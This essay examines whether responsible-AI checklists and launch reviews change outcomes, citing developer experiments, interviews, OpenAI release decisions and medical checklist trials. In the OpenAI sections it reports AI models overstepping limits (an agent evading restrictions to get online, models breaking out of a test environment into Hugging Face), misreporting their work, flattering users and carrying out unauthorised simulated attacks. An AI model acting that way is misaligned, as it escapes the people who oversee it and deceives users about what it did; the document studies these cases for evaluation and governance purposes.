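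Only the group with the tool clearly produced fairer models, but participants' own ratings did not show this difference. Both groups' average rating for the effect on motivation was 2, the highest possible score, so every participant must have given that answer. A company that surveyed its staff after ethics training could get similarly enthusiastic answers whether or not its products had improved.

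People who don't care much about responsible AI probably need a prompt most. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, used a language model to write vivid stories about harm that a practitioner's own system might cause. In one, software schedules lift repairs by how often each lift is used, and so neglects the accessible lift that one disabled employee depends on. The lift breaks down and traps him for hours. The stories had to be concrete, severe, surprising, varied and relevant.

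In an experiment with 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to responsible AI, one group read vivid stories and a comparison group read plainer stories from a simpler prompt. Nahar and colleagues report that the first group spent ten times as long identifying harms, and named five times as many new categories of harm and 3.5 times as many subcategories.

Ratios like these can look dramatic when the comparison group does very little, which is likely among people who think the exercise is irrelevant to them. The researchers also counted the harms people named, and nobody knows how many harms each system would have caused. A longer list may include some that would never happen. Still, serious harms are hard to find without spending time looking, so the result is encouraging for organisations whose staff now rush through the form.

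### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to disagree about whether prompts work, but their comparison groups differed as much as their prompts did:

| Experiment | Tested | Compared with | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braz and colleagues | Security instruction | No instruction | Planted flaws found | Rise from 12% to 54% |
| Braz and colleagues | Instruction and checklist | Instruction alone | Planted flaws found | No significant gain |
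| McNamara and colleagues | Code of ethics | A statement that the company had strong ethical standards | Stated intention | No significant difference |
| Dong and colleagues | Text about bias | The same people's earlier work | Working practices and fairness of the model | More practices, unclear effect on fairness |
| Dong and colleagues | Fairness tool | The same people's earlier work | Working practices and fairness of the model | More practices, fairer models |
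| Nahar and colleagues | Vivid stories | Plainer stories | Time spent and harms named | More of both |

In both clear failures, researchers added a document to a short general prompt, whereas the study of the security instruction compared it with no prompt at all. A simple explanation is that people rarely notice a problem they are not looking for, and a sentence is enough to make them look. This would account for the large effect of the security instruction, and for the students who stored passwords safely only when the task required it. It also fits the data scientists who began to test for bias after reading about discrimination. If attention is the main obstacle, a list of 22 items should add little to a one-line request, as Braz and colleagues found.

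Checklists may also help people remember steps they already know. The 2022 experiment is a weak test of this because reviewing 160 lines of code in one session leaves little to remember, while a team preparing a launch over several months may have dozens of things to check. Checklists should also be more useful when people are interrupted. Reviewers who reported longer interruptions found the log leak less often, but the published analysis does not test whether a checklist reduced that difference.

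A memory aid can't supply missing knowledge. The fairness tool came closer to doing so, because it calculated the differences between groups and showed them to the user. One participant said that without it they would have been reluctant to put so much effort into evaluating fairness by hand. This suggests that a company could replace some checklist items, such as one asking whether the team has compared error rates across groups, by running the comparison automatically and asking the team to explain the result.

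To find harms that nobody has listed, people need to imagine how a system could go wrong. The vivid stories seem to help, and so might a document that makes people think about where their data came from. Nahar and colleagues cite evidence that datasheets, standard descriptions of a dataset's origins and contents, help people notice ethical concerns. The emissions scandal may also have helped, if remembering it let students picture what the software would do. Madaio and colleagues designed their fairness checklist partly to encourage this kind of imagining, with open questions about who a system might harm. None of the experiments shows whether such questions broaden people's thinking as much as a good story does.

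### Problems that are not on the list

A checklist could also make people miss problems by limiting their attention to its items. A reviewer who has answered all 22 questions may feel finished and stop reading. Dong and colleagues mention an interview study by Balayn and colleagues, which found that fairness toolkits raised awareness but could also encourage a checkbox culture and draw attention away from broader harms.

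The experiments could hardly have detected whether checklists made participants overlook problems that the lists didn't cover. Braz and colleagues tried to remove every problem from the code except two planted flaws, both of which the lists covered. Dong and colleagues scored participants against a fixed set of practices and compared the participants' models on one kind of unfairness.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a system has ten serious problems and a checklist covers six of them. Without the list, a reviewer finds on average 30% of both the covered and the uncovered problems, or 3 in total. The list raises the detection rate to 50% for the covered problems but lowers it to 10% for the others, so the reviewer now finds 3 covered problems and 0.4 uncovered ones. An experiment that counts only covered problems would show a rise from 1.8 to 3, or 67%. The true rise is from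 3 to 3.4, about 13%, and the system could end up less safe if the four uncovered problems are the worst ones.

Researchers could test for this by planting some flaws that the list covers and others that it doesn't. The same design would show whether a general instruction to look for security flaws makes reviewers worse at finding ordinary bugs. The 54% detection rate covers only security flaws, so it doesn't measure how many other defects the reviewers missed.

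### From the experiment to the workplace

A checklist that helped code reviewers find 60% of flaws instead of 50% would be worth having. To have a good chance of detecting a gain of that size, an experiment would need nearly 400 reviewers in each group, about ten times as many as Braz and colleagues had. Experienced developers are expensive to recruit, which is partly why the experiments are small. The small samples are less of a problem for the security instruction, because its effect was so large.

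The effect may still be smaller at work. Participants who read that the researchers were interested in security problems could guess that the code had some, and it had two flaws in 160 lines. Real reviewers may read thousands of lines that contain no serious flaw, and they may stop noticing a reminder that appears at the top of every review. Nahar and colleagues raise a similar doubt about nudges and games for ethics training, which can produce a burst of activity without a lasting change in habits. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether the benefit faded.

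Volunteers may also be unusually willing to take a prompt seriously. Before their experiment, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that already had templates and training for responsible AI. A data scientist filling in a design template skipped the sections on fairness and validation. A developer said she would use the assessment templates only if she had to, and another team completed theirs after finishing the system, to show clients that it had complied. The researchers saw only part of the work at one organisation, but a prompt that works on volunteers can't help people who fill in the template that late.

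Checklists may also be more useful in practice than in these experiments, where code reviewers, survey participants and data scientists all worked alone. The AI fairness checklist by Madaio and colleagues is meant to start a conversation between people with different knowledge. Even if the checklist itself taught neither of them anything, a security specialist in that conversation could tell the reviewer who trusted MD5 that it was no longer safe.

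The tasks were also much simpler than judging a current AI system. A reviewer can find a weak password algorithm by reading a line of code, and a data scientist can calculate an error rate for each group. Nobody in these experiments had to find out whether a model would overstep its instructions during a long task. That behaviour may depend on circumstances the developers have not thought to create. A checklist could remind them to look for it, but they would still need a test that brings it out.

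## Whether findings change launch decisions

Finding a serious problem makes an AI system safer only if someone then repairs the system, restricts it or holds it back. The worked example assumed that the company acts on 70% of what its checks find, but real figures are scarce. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. This is a share of auditors, not of recommendations, so companies could still be following most of the advice they get. If each auditor had made ten recommendations, and each recommendation had an independent 85% chance of being adopted, about 80% of auditors would still have seen at least one ignored.

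A finding is more likely to change a release if the company set a threshold in advance, a named person can stop the launch, there is time for repairs, and overruling the finding has consequences for whoever does it. Interviews with people who review AI products show that these conditions are often missing.

### Reviews that leave the product unchanged

Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The researchers explain what they heard using decoupling, a concept from the sociology of organisations. Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal procedures and what its staff do, or between what staff do and the results their work is supposed to produce. For example, a school principal can introduce a new teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even if teachers do follow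 it, the school may play down the measures that would show whether the policy works.

The false ticks in the Copenhagen operating theatre showed a gap between procedure and practice. A company could close that gap, with reviewers who examine every launch thoroughly, and still release the same products as before. Ali and colleagues think AI ethics is especially prone to this second problem. They draw on Bromley and Powell, who argued that practices become disconnected from results when the results are hard to measure and when employees promote a cause that comes from outside the organisation.

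One interviewee, whom the researchers call Siva, was a director at a large company and had never consulted its fairness team. He said that launches went through review and had their own metrics, and that ethical problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva could not tell from the reviews alone whether problems were rare or the reviews were bad at finding them.

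Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. Some of these companies had mature procedures, with several checkpoints before release and specific people who had to approve each stage. Senior leaders read the documentation closely enough to question data that looked cherry-picked. Yet when asked how product teams made their final decisions, 12 of the 26 said that they had little insight into this or that ethics was only one consideration among many. One of them, whose team had built a fairness metric into the company's A/B testing platform, said, "Getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another."

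Both studies rely mostly on interviews with people whose advice product teams turned down. Product managers might describe the same disputes differently, and some of the advice may have been wrong. Many of the more than 150 people Ali and colleagues approached declined to take part, often because of confidentiality agreements. Neither study counts how many findings led to a change, so the interviews are better evidence of why findings fail to change products than of how often this happens.

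### Thresholds

A threshold is a test result at which the company has decided, before testing, not to launch. The timing matters because people who want to launch can usually find a reason to accept a result they already know.

Ali and colleagues interviewed a man who used to recommend fairness tools to engineers. They would ask him, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" He often had no clear answer, because there was no legal standard and the right number depended on what fairness meant for the system. The engineers' other goals were measured in numbers, such as revenue or monthly users, and their careers depended on those numbers. Another interviewee, Dave, remembered early advice that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's "North Star" metrics, the few figures that all its teams work towards.

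Without a threshold, anyone who wants to slow a product down has to prove that it is harmful. James interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving its platform unrestricted than by restricting it, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. With a threshold, the product team has to show that the system falls within the limit.

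Madaio and colleagues left pass marks out of their fairness checklist because teams could game them. The concern is reasonable, but without pass marks, engineers still don't know what result is good enough. A company could block the launch of any system that falls below a pass mark, while reviewers may still hold back one that meets it. Teams would then gain less from gaming the test, though they would still gain something.

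Reaching a risk threshold can change a launch without stopping it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for two models released in November, places both at the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI released them with additional safeguards and planned to offer the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small, separately approved group. Whether these changes were large enough depends on how well the safeguards work.

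### Who can stop a launch

In both interview studies, product managers controlled the schedule and often the money. Ethics staff could measure a problem with little resistance, because measuring it didn't interfere with anyone's plans, but they met resistance when they asked for a change. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice president was willing to support the ethics team if it got in the way of a launch.

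Formal procedures did not always ensure that findings affected launch decisions. An applied scientist told Ahlawat and colleagues that when their team joined a major project three months before release, it was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," even though the company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures. A record of the review could have been accurate without showing whether the review had any influence.

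The outcome was often a compromise. On a generative AI product, the same scientist's team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs that people could misuse. The product team refused because it saw the feature as an exciting selling point, but it accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. A case like this is hard to score with the formula from the worked example, in which a company either acts on a finding or doesn't. Counting accepted recommendations would make the company look responsive even if it had rejected the most important one.

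It isn't obvious that ethics staff should have a veto. Several of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed saw their role as providing information. The applied scientist was frustrated that product teams cut corners, but thought product managers should make the final decision because a model also has to be useful and affordable. A reviewer responsible only for preventing harm has little reason to approve anything doubtful, and a manager responsible only for revenue has little reason to delay a launch. Someone senior enough to be responsible for both would be better placed to decide, provided they receive the full finding.

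Lawyers had power that ethics staff lacked. One participant said that if a single lawyer says a regulation requires a change, this "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." Half of those interviewed described taking guidance from legal and policy staff or setting priorities by regulatory risk. Ahlawat and colleagues found that this worked better than any other tactic, but it also narrowed what the ethics teams did. Some had to neglect work on explaining AI decisions to users because compliance took so much of their time. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when a problem carries no near-term legal risk and fixing it would hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today."

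Ethics staff also need authority that lasts, and each reorganisation can separate them from the people they have persuaded. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. Some participants in the later study lost their jobs before or after their interviews. One company had laid off a senior ethics employee, and a volunteer had informally taken over some of the work.

People with clear authority to act may not use it quickly. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. An automatic stop would have prevented that delay, but it would also interrupt training for every false alarm.

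### Time for repairs

Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after they had trained a model. By then, a thorough fix, such as collecting better data, would usually mean missing the deadline. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, because the team could still change direction easily. Gabriel, who reviewed projects at a large company, thought early involvement would prevent most of the anger about delays, and wondered why teams came to him so late.

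Part of the answer is that product teams and ethics teams plan over different periods. Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said product teams told them about goals for the next two weeks to three months, while the ethics teams wanted to anticipate problems much further ahead. One manager who tried to keep track of upcoming launches found that some release dates were secret even within the company.

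Late findings lead to superficial repairs. The applied scientist estimated that product teams would choose "band-aid" fixes nine times out of ten if nobody who worked on responsible AI was involved. One company introduced a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems. Such a repair counts as acting on a finding, but it may only keep the next test from detecting the defect.

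Some teams instead agree to make essential repairs before launch and the rest over the next few releases. This can be sensible for minor problems. But a repair that takes longer than the product team's planning cycle competes with new features in every cycle, and Ahlawat and colleagues found that such work was likely to be put off repeatedly. A company that postpones repairs should therefore record how many it schedules and how many it later completes.

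### The cost of overruling a finding

Suppose a product manager knows about a serious defect and would lose 10 points on her employer's performance scale by delaying the launch. If she launches, there is a 5% chance of a public scandal, in which she would lose 50 points and the company would lose 1,000. Her expected loss is 2.5 points from launching and 10 from delaying, so she launches. The company's expected loss from launching is 50 points, so it would prefer to wait unless it would lose more than that from the delay. The harm to users may be greater still, and neither calculation includes it.

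A company could require her to sign a statement that she has read the finding and decided to launch anyway. A scandal would then harm her more, because she could no longer claim ignorance. But with these numbers, the harm would have to reach 200 points before she preferred to wait, so a signature alone may not be enough. Legal requirements make a penalty more likely as well as larger, which helps explain why they worked better in the interviews.

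In practice, the consequences often fell on the person who raised the concern. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that loudly calling for "more brakes" was risky because the process did not provide for it. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to find a serious problem close to a launch one day and have to act as a whistleblower without protection. If reviewers keep quiet for these reasons, the share of findings that a company acts on may look high because the most difficult problems never become official findings.

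Participants at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that generative AI products had launched with faults that were already known internally and that dominated the news after release. In some cases, the product team had other priorities. In others, people had argued that some risk was acceptable and that they needed to see how the public would use the product. The argument about public use is partly reasonable, because no team can foresee every use. It is more convincing if the company decides before launch which results would make it withdraw the product.

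Incentives change after a scandal. Ethics teams gained unusual control over products during such crises and could sometimes turn an emergency repair into a permanent project. OpenAI made one of its two best-known recent launch decisions before such a period and the other after it.

### Two decisions at OpenAI

When OpenAI launched its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, it had set no threshold for sycophancy, and the expert testers who had doubts about the update could not block the launch. OpenAI promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, and to let bad behaviour stop a launch, only after it had withdrawn the update.

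OpenAI said on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, where it was to handle complex tasks with less human help. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond the task it had permission to do without checking with the user, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. However, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its limits.

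| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of a problem | Testers' impression that the model felt slightly off | Worse results than its predecessor on two safety evaluations |
| Evidence in favour | Good test scores and user ratings | More persistence on difficult tasks |
| Decision | Launch | No launch |
| What followed | OpenAI began to restore the old version three days after the rollout was complete | OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |

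OpenAI may have learned from its mistakes. Besides the new sycophancy evaluations, it wrote a test after its models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in its public version, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Some of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems were of this kind, so the test could have contributed to the decision to shelve it.

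Commercial interest could also explain the difference. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff, besides citing regulations, often tried to win over product teams by presenting a concern as a matter of product quality. Kate, who had worked at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team and instead offered to help it make a better product. Customers buy an agent to delegate tasks, so one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work is a bad product. The safety concern in 2026 therefore largely agreed with the company's usual measures of success. The 2025 concern, sycophancy, conflicted with them because the users who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o liked it.

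These two cases don't show which explanation is right. If OpenAI held back a model that was legal and that users loved, but that its own evaluations showed to be harmful, that would be much better evidence that its findings alone can change a launch decision.

### What would have happened without the tests

It is fairly clear that OpenAI would have launched the GPT-4o update even if the expert testers had never tried it, so their finding did not protect users from that release. Any benefit came later, through the changes OpenAI made to its process.

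Without its internal tests, OpenAI would probably have planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but it might not have kept to that plan. A few days before shelving the model, the company had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models because of the agent that got online. Mint notes that the agent was a different model, but a release that depended on tool use might well have been delayed anyway. OpenAI was also under pressure after a summer of security incidents, and its chief executive had backed calls for slower development. The tests may have prevented a harmful release, or they may have given the company a specific reason for a delay that was already likely.

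If the model had reached users, OpenAI could have withdrawn it, as it did with GPT-4o, but only if someone had noticed the problem. Flattery is visible in a conversation, and the company recognised it within days. When an agent gives a false account of its work, the user may have no other evidence of what it did, so the fault could last much longer. A check before release is therefore more useful for this kind of defect than for one that users will quickly report.

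The delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped the earlier model. Users waited between two and a half and seven weeks past the planned October release for an improved Astra. By then, OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models, with their internet access cut off. A short delay can still be valuable if the company uses it to repair the fault, so the important comparison is between the new model and the one it replaced.

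According to the system card for GPT-6.2, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as people intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work, then released a successor that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of reporting. The new fault may be much milder, since leaving out an obstacle is less serious than claiming to have done something it hadn't, and the rest of the model's behaviour may have improved enough to justify the release. OpenAI may also have loosened its standards between September and November.

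The system card describes one finding that led to a fix. OpenAI saw that the new models had become easier to jailbreak (trick into answering requests they should refuse), and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Thezvi thinks this only partly solved the problem. He also argues that similar alignment scores are a bad sign, because newer models face harder situations and their test results may be more misleading. That concern is about whether the tests predict how a model behaves in use, which is separate from whether OpenAI acts on the results.

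### What outsiders cannot verify

The public accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra give only a general description of the standard it failed. The Free Press Journal points out that the original newspaper report did not name the two evaluations on which the model did worse. Outsiders also don't know how much worse it did or how many evaluations OpenAI ran, so they can't tell how strong the finding was.

Suppose a company runs 40 evaluations on a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one. By chance, the new model will score lower on about 20 of them. Even if the company counts only declines large enough that chance would produce them one time in 20, it should still expect two. A rule against any decline would block almost every launch, so a company needs to decide in advance how large a decline must be to stop a launch. Jain's description of the model's conduct suggests that the two bad results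 were more than noise, but the count alone doesn't show this.

Whether a model looks safe also depends on which test is used. On OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised target far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. The two tests put the models in different situations, so both results may be right. But a company that can choose which evaluation counts after seeing the results has a lot of control over whether its model passes.

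Outsiders also can't see the decisions to launch despite a warning. A company under scrutiny has good reason to announce that it shelved a model for safety, and much less reason to announce that it overruled a warning. Interviews have the opposite bias, because frustrated reviewers are likely to remember the warnings that managers ignored. To estimate how often findings change launches, a researcher would need a company's full list of serious findings, the decision on each one, and the date the company set its threshold.

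OpenAI may already have results that could settle part of the question. It publishes safety documentation for the models it deploys, but not for models that never reach users. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released in October, covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, and includes tests of whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If it ran the same tests on GPT-6.1 Astra and published the scores beside those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders could see whether the model it released was better than the one it held back.

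## What trials of medical checklists found

An AI company could carry out every check and act on every finding without reducing harm to its users. None of the experiments on developers followed a system after release to see whether harm fell, but medical researchers have run trials that measured harm to patients. They randomly assigned whole hospitals or units to use a checklist or carry on as usual, then counted the patients who died or had complications. Some trials also measured how staff worked and how safe staff thought their unit was, so a single trial can show whether practice, perceptions and outcomes change together.

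### Intensive care in Brazil

*A Cluster Randomised Trial of a Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention* (Cavalcanti, Bozza and colleagues, 2015) tested a daily checklist in 118 Brazilian intensive care units, in a trial known as CHECKLIST-ICU. In 59 units, chosen at random, the team went through the checklist on its rounds and set goals for each patient, and a clinician later reminded colleagues of those goals. The other 59 units carried on as usual. The checklist covered 11 care processes, such as preventing infections and blood clots, adjusting sedation and judging whether a patient could come off the ventilator. The randomised phase included 6,761 patients and ran from April to November 2014, according to *Organizational factors associated with target sedation on the first 48 h*, a later analysis of the same data.

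In the table, a ratio of 1 means the two groups of units did not differ. The last three rows are odds ratios.

| Measure | Ratio, checklist units to the others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation with smaller, safer breaths | 1.14 | 1.03 to 1.26 |
| Days when patients were lightly sedated or alert | 1.19 | 1.00 to 1.42 |
| Use of central venous catheters | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Use of urinary catheters | 0.86 | 0.80 to 0.93 |
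| Staff ratings of teamwork | 1.30 | 1.08 to 1.57 |
| Staff ratings of the safety climate | 1.27 | 1.02 to 1.57 |
| Deaths in hospital (adjusted) | 1.02 | 0.82 to 1.26 |

Taken at face value, the results show that the checklist improved four of the seven care processes the researchers measured and that staff felt better about safety, but patients died about as often as they did without it.

The gains are less certain than the table suggests. The trial compared several outcomes, so some differences may look significant by chance, as can happen when a company runs many evaluations on a new model. Medical Xpress' *Multifaceted quality improvement intervention does not reduce risk of death in ICUs* (2016) reports that after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, only the fall in urinary catheter use remained significant. The trial therefore doesn't establish that staff perceptions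 improved. Staff also knew about their unit's new safety programme, which may have influenced their answers. Still, chance would rarely produce four significant results out of seven, so practice probably changed in some way beyond catheter use.

In the checklist units, 32.9% of patients died in hospital, compared with 34.8% in the others. This small apparent benefit, an unadjusted odds ratio of 0.92, disappeared when the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for each unit's earlier death rate, which suggests that the checklist group had slightly better prospects from the start. The confidence interval is also wide. For a unit where 34.8% of patients die, it corresponds to a death rate of about 30% to 40% with the checklist. The trial found no evidence that the checklist reduced deaths, but it can't rule out a worthwhile reduction.

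The Brazilian trial found no difference in any clinical outcome, but a study without a comparison group found some improvement. In *Impact of random safety analyses on structure, process and outcome indicators*, Bodí, Oliva and colleagues (2017) followed two Spanish intensive care units for a year while a senior doctor checked random samples of patients against a list of 37 safety measures. Pneumonia among ventilated patients fell significantly from the year before. In the one hospital that surveyed its staff, positive answers about the safety climate rose from 58% to 70%. But 67 people answered the first survey and only 48 the last. The loss of those 19 people would account for the whole rise if about 29% of their answers had been positive.

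### Childbirth in India

The BetterBirth trial had a larger effect on practice (*Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India*). Semrau, Hirschhorn and colleagues (2017) matched 120 health facilities in Uttar Pradesh into 60 pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the coaching programme. Nurses visited as coaches for eight months, twice a week at first and monthly by the end. They encouraged birth attendants to use the checklist and helped them work out what was getting in the way of good care. They provided no clinical training or money, and no supplies except paper copies of the checklist.

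Independent observers watched births at 15 of the pairs. Two months into the programme, coached attendants carried out 73% of 18 essential practices, compared with 42% for attendants without coaching. At 12 months, four months after the coaching ended, the figures were 62% and 44%.

The researchers then followed more than 157,000 births to see whether the baby was stillborn, the mother or baby died within seven days, or the mother reported a serious complication such as heavy bleeding or a seizure. At least one of these happened in 15.1% of births at the coached facilities and 15.3% at the others, a relative risk of 0.99. Death rates, considered separately, also did not differ significantly.

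The 95% interval runs from 0.83 to 1.18, so it just includes the 15% reduction that Semrau and colleagues designed the trial to detect. The interval is wide for so many births because the researchers randomised facilities, and some facilities had ten times the rate of bad outcomes of others. A rough calculation suggests that the result is about as precise as one from 3,000 unrelated births.

### Surgery

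The WHO surgical checklist owes much of its reputation to a 2009 study by Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*. They collected data on 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before introducing the checklist, and on another 3,955 afterward. The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%.

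The researchers also recorded whether each patient received all six of a set of basic safety measures, such as antibiotics at the right time and a count of the sponges. Overall, that share rose from 34% to 57%. Hospital by hospital, though, the complications did not follow the measures:

| Hospital | Patients who received all six measures, before and after | Patients with complications, before and after |
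|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% → 94% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 | 4% → 55% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | 31% → 51% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | 67% → 64% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0% → 0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | 1% → 18% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | 47% → 92% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | 0% → 52% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

Better use of antibiotics can easily explain the improvement at Hospital 5. No patient there received all six measures, but correct use of antibiotics rose from 30% to 96% of patients, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. It is harder to explain why complications fell by two fifths at Hospital 1, which was already carrying out nearly all the measures. The team introductions and briefings that came with the checklist may have helped, but Haynes and colleagues could not measure how often those took place. Alternatively, something else may have changed at the hospital that would have reduced complications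 even without the checklist.

A before-and-after study cannot by itself separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period. Hospitals may have joined after an unusually bad few months and returned to normal, or improved for some other reason. Staff may have taken more care because researchers were counting their mistakes. Haynes and colleagues had answers to some of these objections. The study took less than a year, complications in a large group of US hospitals had hardly changed around that time, and the results were similar whether or not a data collector was in the room. But staff still knew about the study when no data collector was present. A randomised trial deals with most of these problems because a general improvement or extra care would also show up in the comparison group, provided that researchers watch both groups equally closely.

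Study design can't explain all the disagreement between the surgical studies. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared operations in Ontario before and after hospitals adopted surgical checklists. Like Haynes's study, theirs had no separate comparison group, but it found no significant fall in deaths or complications. One difference is that each of Haynes's hospitals had a local researcher in charge of introducing the checklist and the support of its management, while hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists under a provincial requirement to report their use.

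A randomised trial in Norway, reported in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015), found a large benefit. Five surgical specialties at two hospitals adopted the checklist one after another in random order (a stepped-wedge design). Complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4% of operations, according to a later article by the same researchers, *Impact of the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*.

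*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, criticises the Norwegian trial for leaving out the 25.6% of operations in the checklist phase in which teams did not follow the checklist properly. Teams may skip a checklist when an operation is urgent or going badly, so leaving those operations out can make the rest look safer. If the 12.4% complication rate excludes those operations, their own rate would have to be about 42%, more than three times as high, to account for the whole fall. That seems too high, so the exclusion probably explains at most part of the improvement. The checklist phase also included more emergency surgery, which should have made the checklist look worse.

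The review also covers a trial in India that randomised 700 individual patients. Deaths, bleeding and wound complications fell with the checklist, but the total complication rate did not. The surgical teams knew which group each patient was in, and they may have carried habits from the checklist into operations that didn't use it, which would hide some of its effect.

### Whether the items prevent harm

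A checklist can't help much if its items have little to do with the harm. Surgical antibiotics are a good test because earlier studies had estimated their effect. According to Haynes and colleagues, giving them correctly cuts wound infections by 33% to 88%. Correct use rose from 56% to 83% of patients across the eight hospitals. If the earlier estimates apply to these patients, that increase should have lowered the infection rate from 6.2% to between 5.5% and 3.3%. The rate fell to 3.4%, so better use of antibiotics could explain most of the fall, but only if their effect is near the top of the estimated range.

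AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of a quality improvement intervention with daily round checklists* (2017) also reports a success in intensive care, crediting the Keystone ICU programme, which used a checklist, with nearly eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections. Steps for keeping a catheter clean act directly on the infections they are meant to prevent. CHECKLIST-ICU tested whether a checklist reduced deaths, which is harder to achieve because many intensive care patients die of the illness that brought them there. Removing urinary catheters sooner may spare patients some infections without noticeably changing how many die. The Brazilian researchers suggested that their checklist items might have very little effect on deaths.

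The childbirth checklist's failure is more surprising, because each of its items was supported by evidence, which for handwashing dates back to the 1840s. Semrau, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, compared the care given at 3,274 births observed during the trial with what happened to the babies. No single practice was clearly linked to deaths, but each additional practice that an attendant carried out was associated with 22% lower odds that a baby born alive would die within a week.

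If the extra practices had caused that difference, the roughly 5.6 of 18 practices that BetterBirth added at two months would have cut the odds of an early death by about three quarters. Even the smaller gap at 12 months, about 3.2 practices, would have more than halved the odds. But the trial found no significant difference, so most of the link must come from something else. For example, better facilities may both do more of the practices and lose fewer babies.

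Some checklist items are linked to survival because the outcome affects whether staff complete them. Among babies whom attendants weighed, 20.7 in 1,000 died within a week, compared with 61.5 in 1,000 of those they did not weigh, but attendants generally did not weigh babies who died soon after birth. A software company that found fewer incidents after launches with complete checklists could wrongly credit the checklists, because a team whose project is in trouble may have no time to fill in the form.

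### Delivery, skills and equipment

Poor delivery of the programmes does not convincingly explain the two large null results. Cavalcanti and colleagues report good adherence to the procedure in Brazil. In India, coaches made an average of 42 of their 43 planned visits, and the programme led birth attendants to carry out far more of the practices on the checklist. Outcomes there were no better during the months of intensive coaching than later.

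Attendants at the coached facilities may still have done too little to reduce deaths. They cleaned their hands properly in only 35% of births. They placed 79% of babies against the mother's skin but kept only 19% there for an hour. Semrau and colleagues suggest that care may have to reach a higher standard before fewer people die. The trial can't test this, because no group of facilities came close to carrying out every practice.

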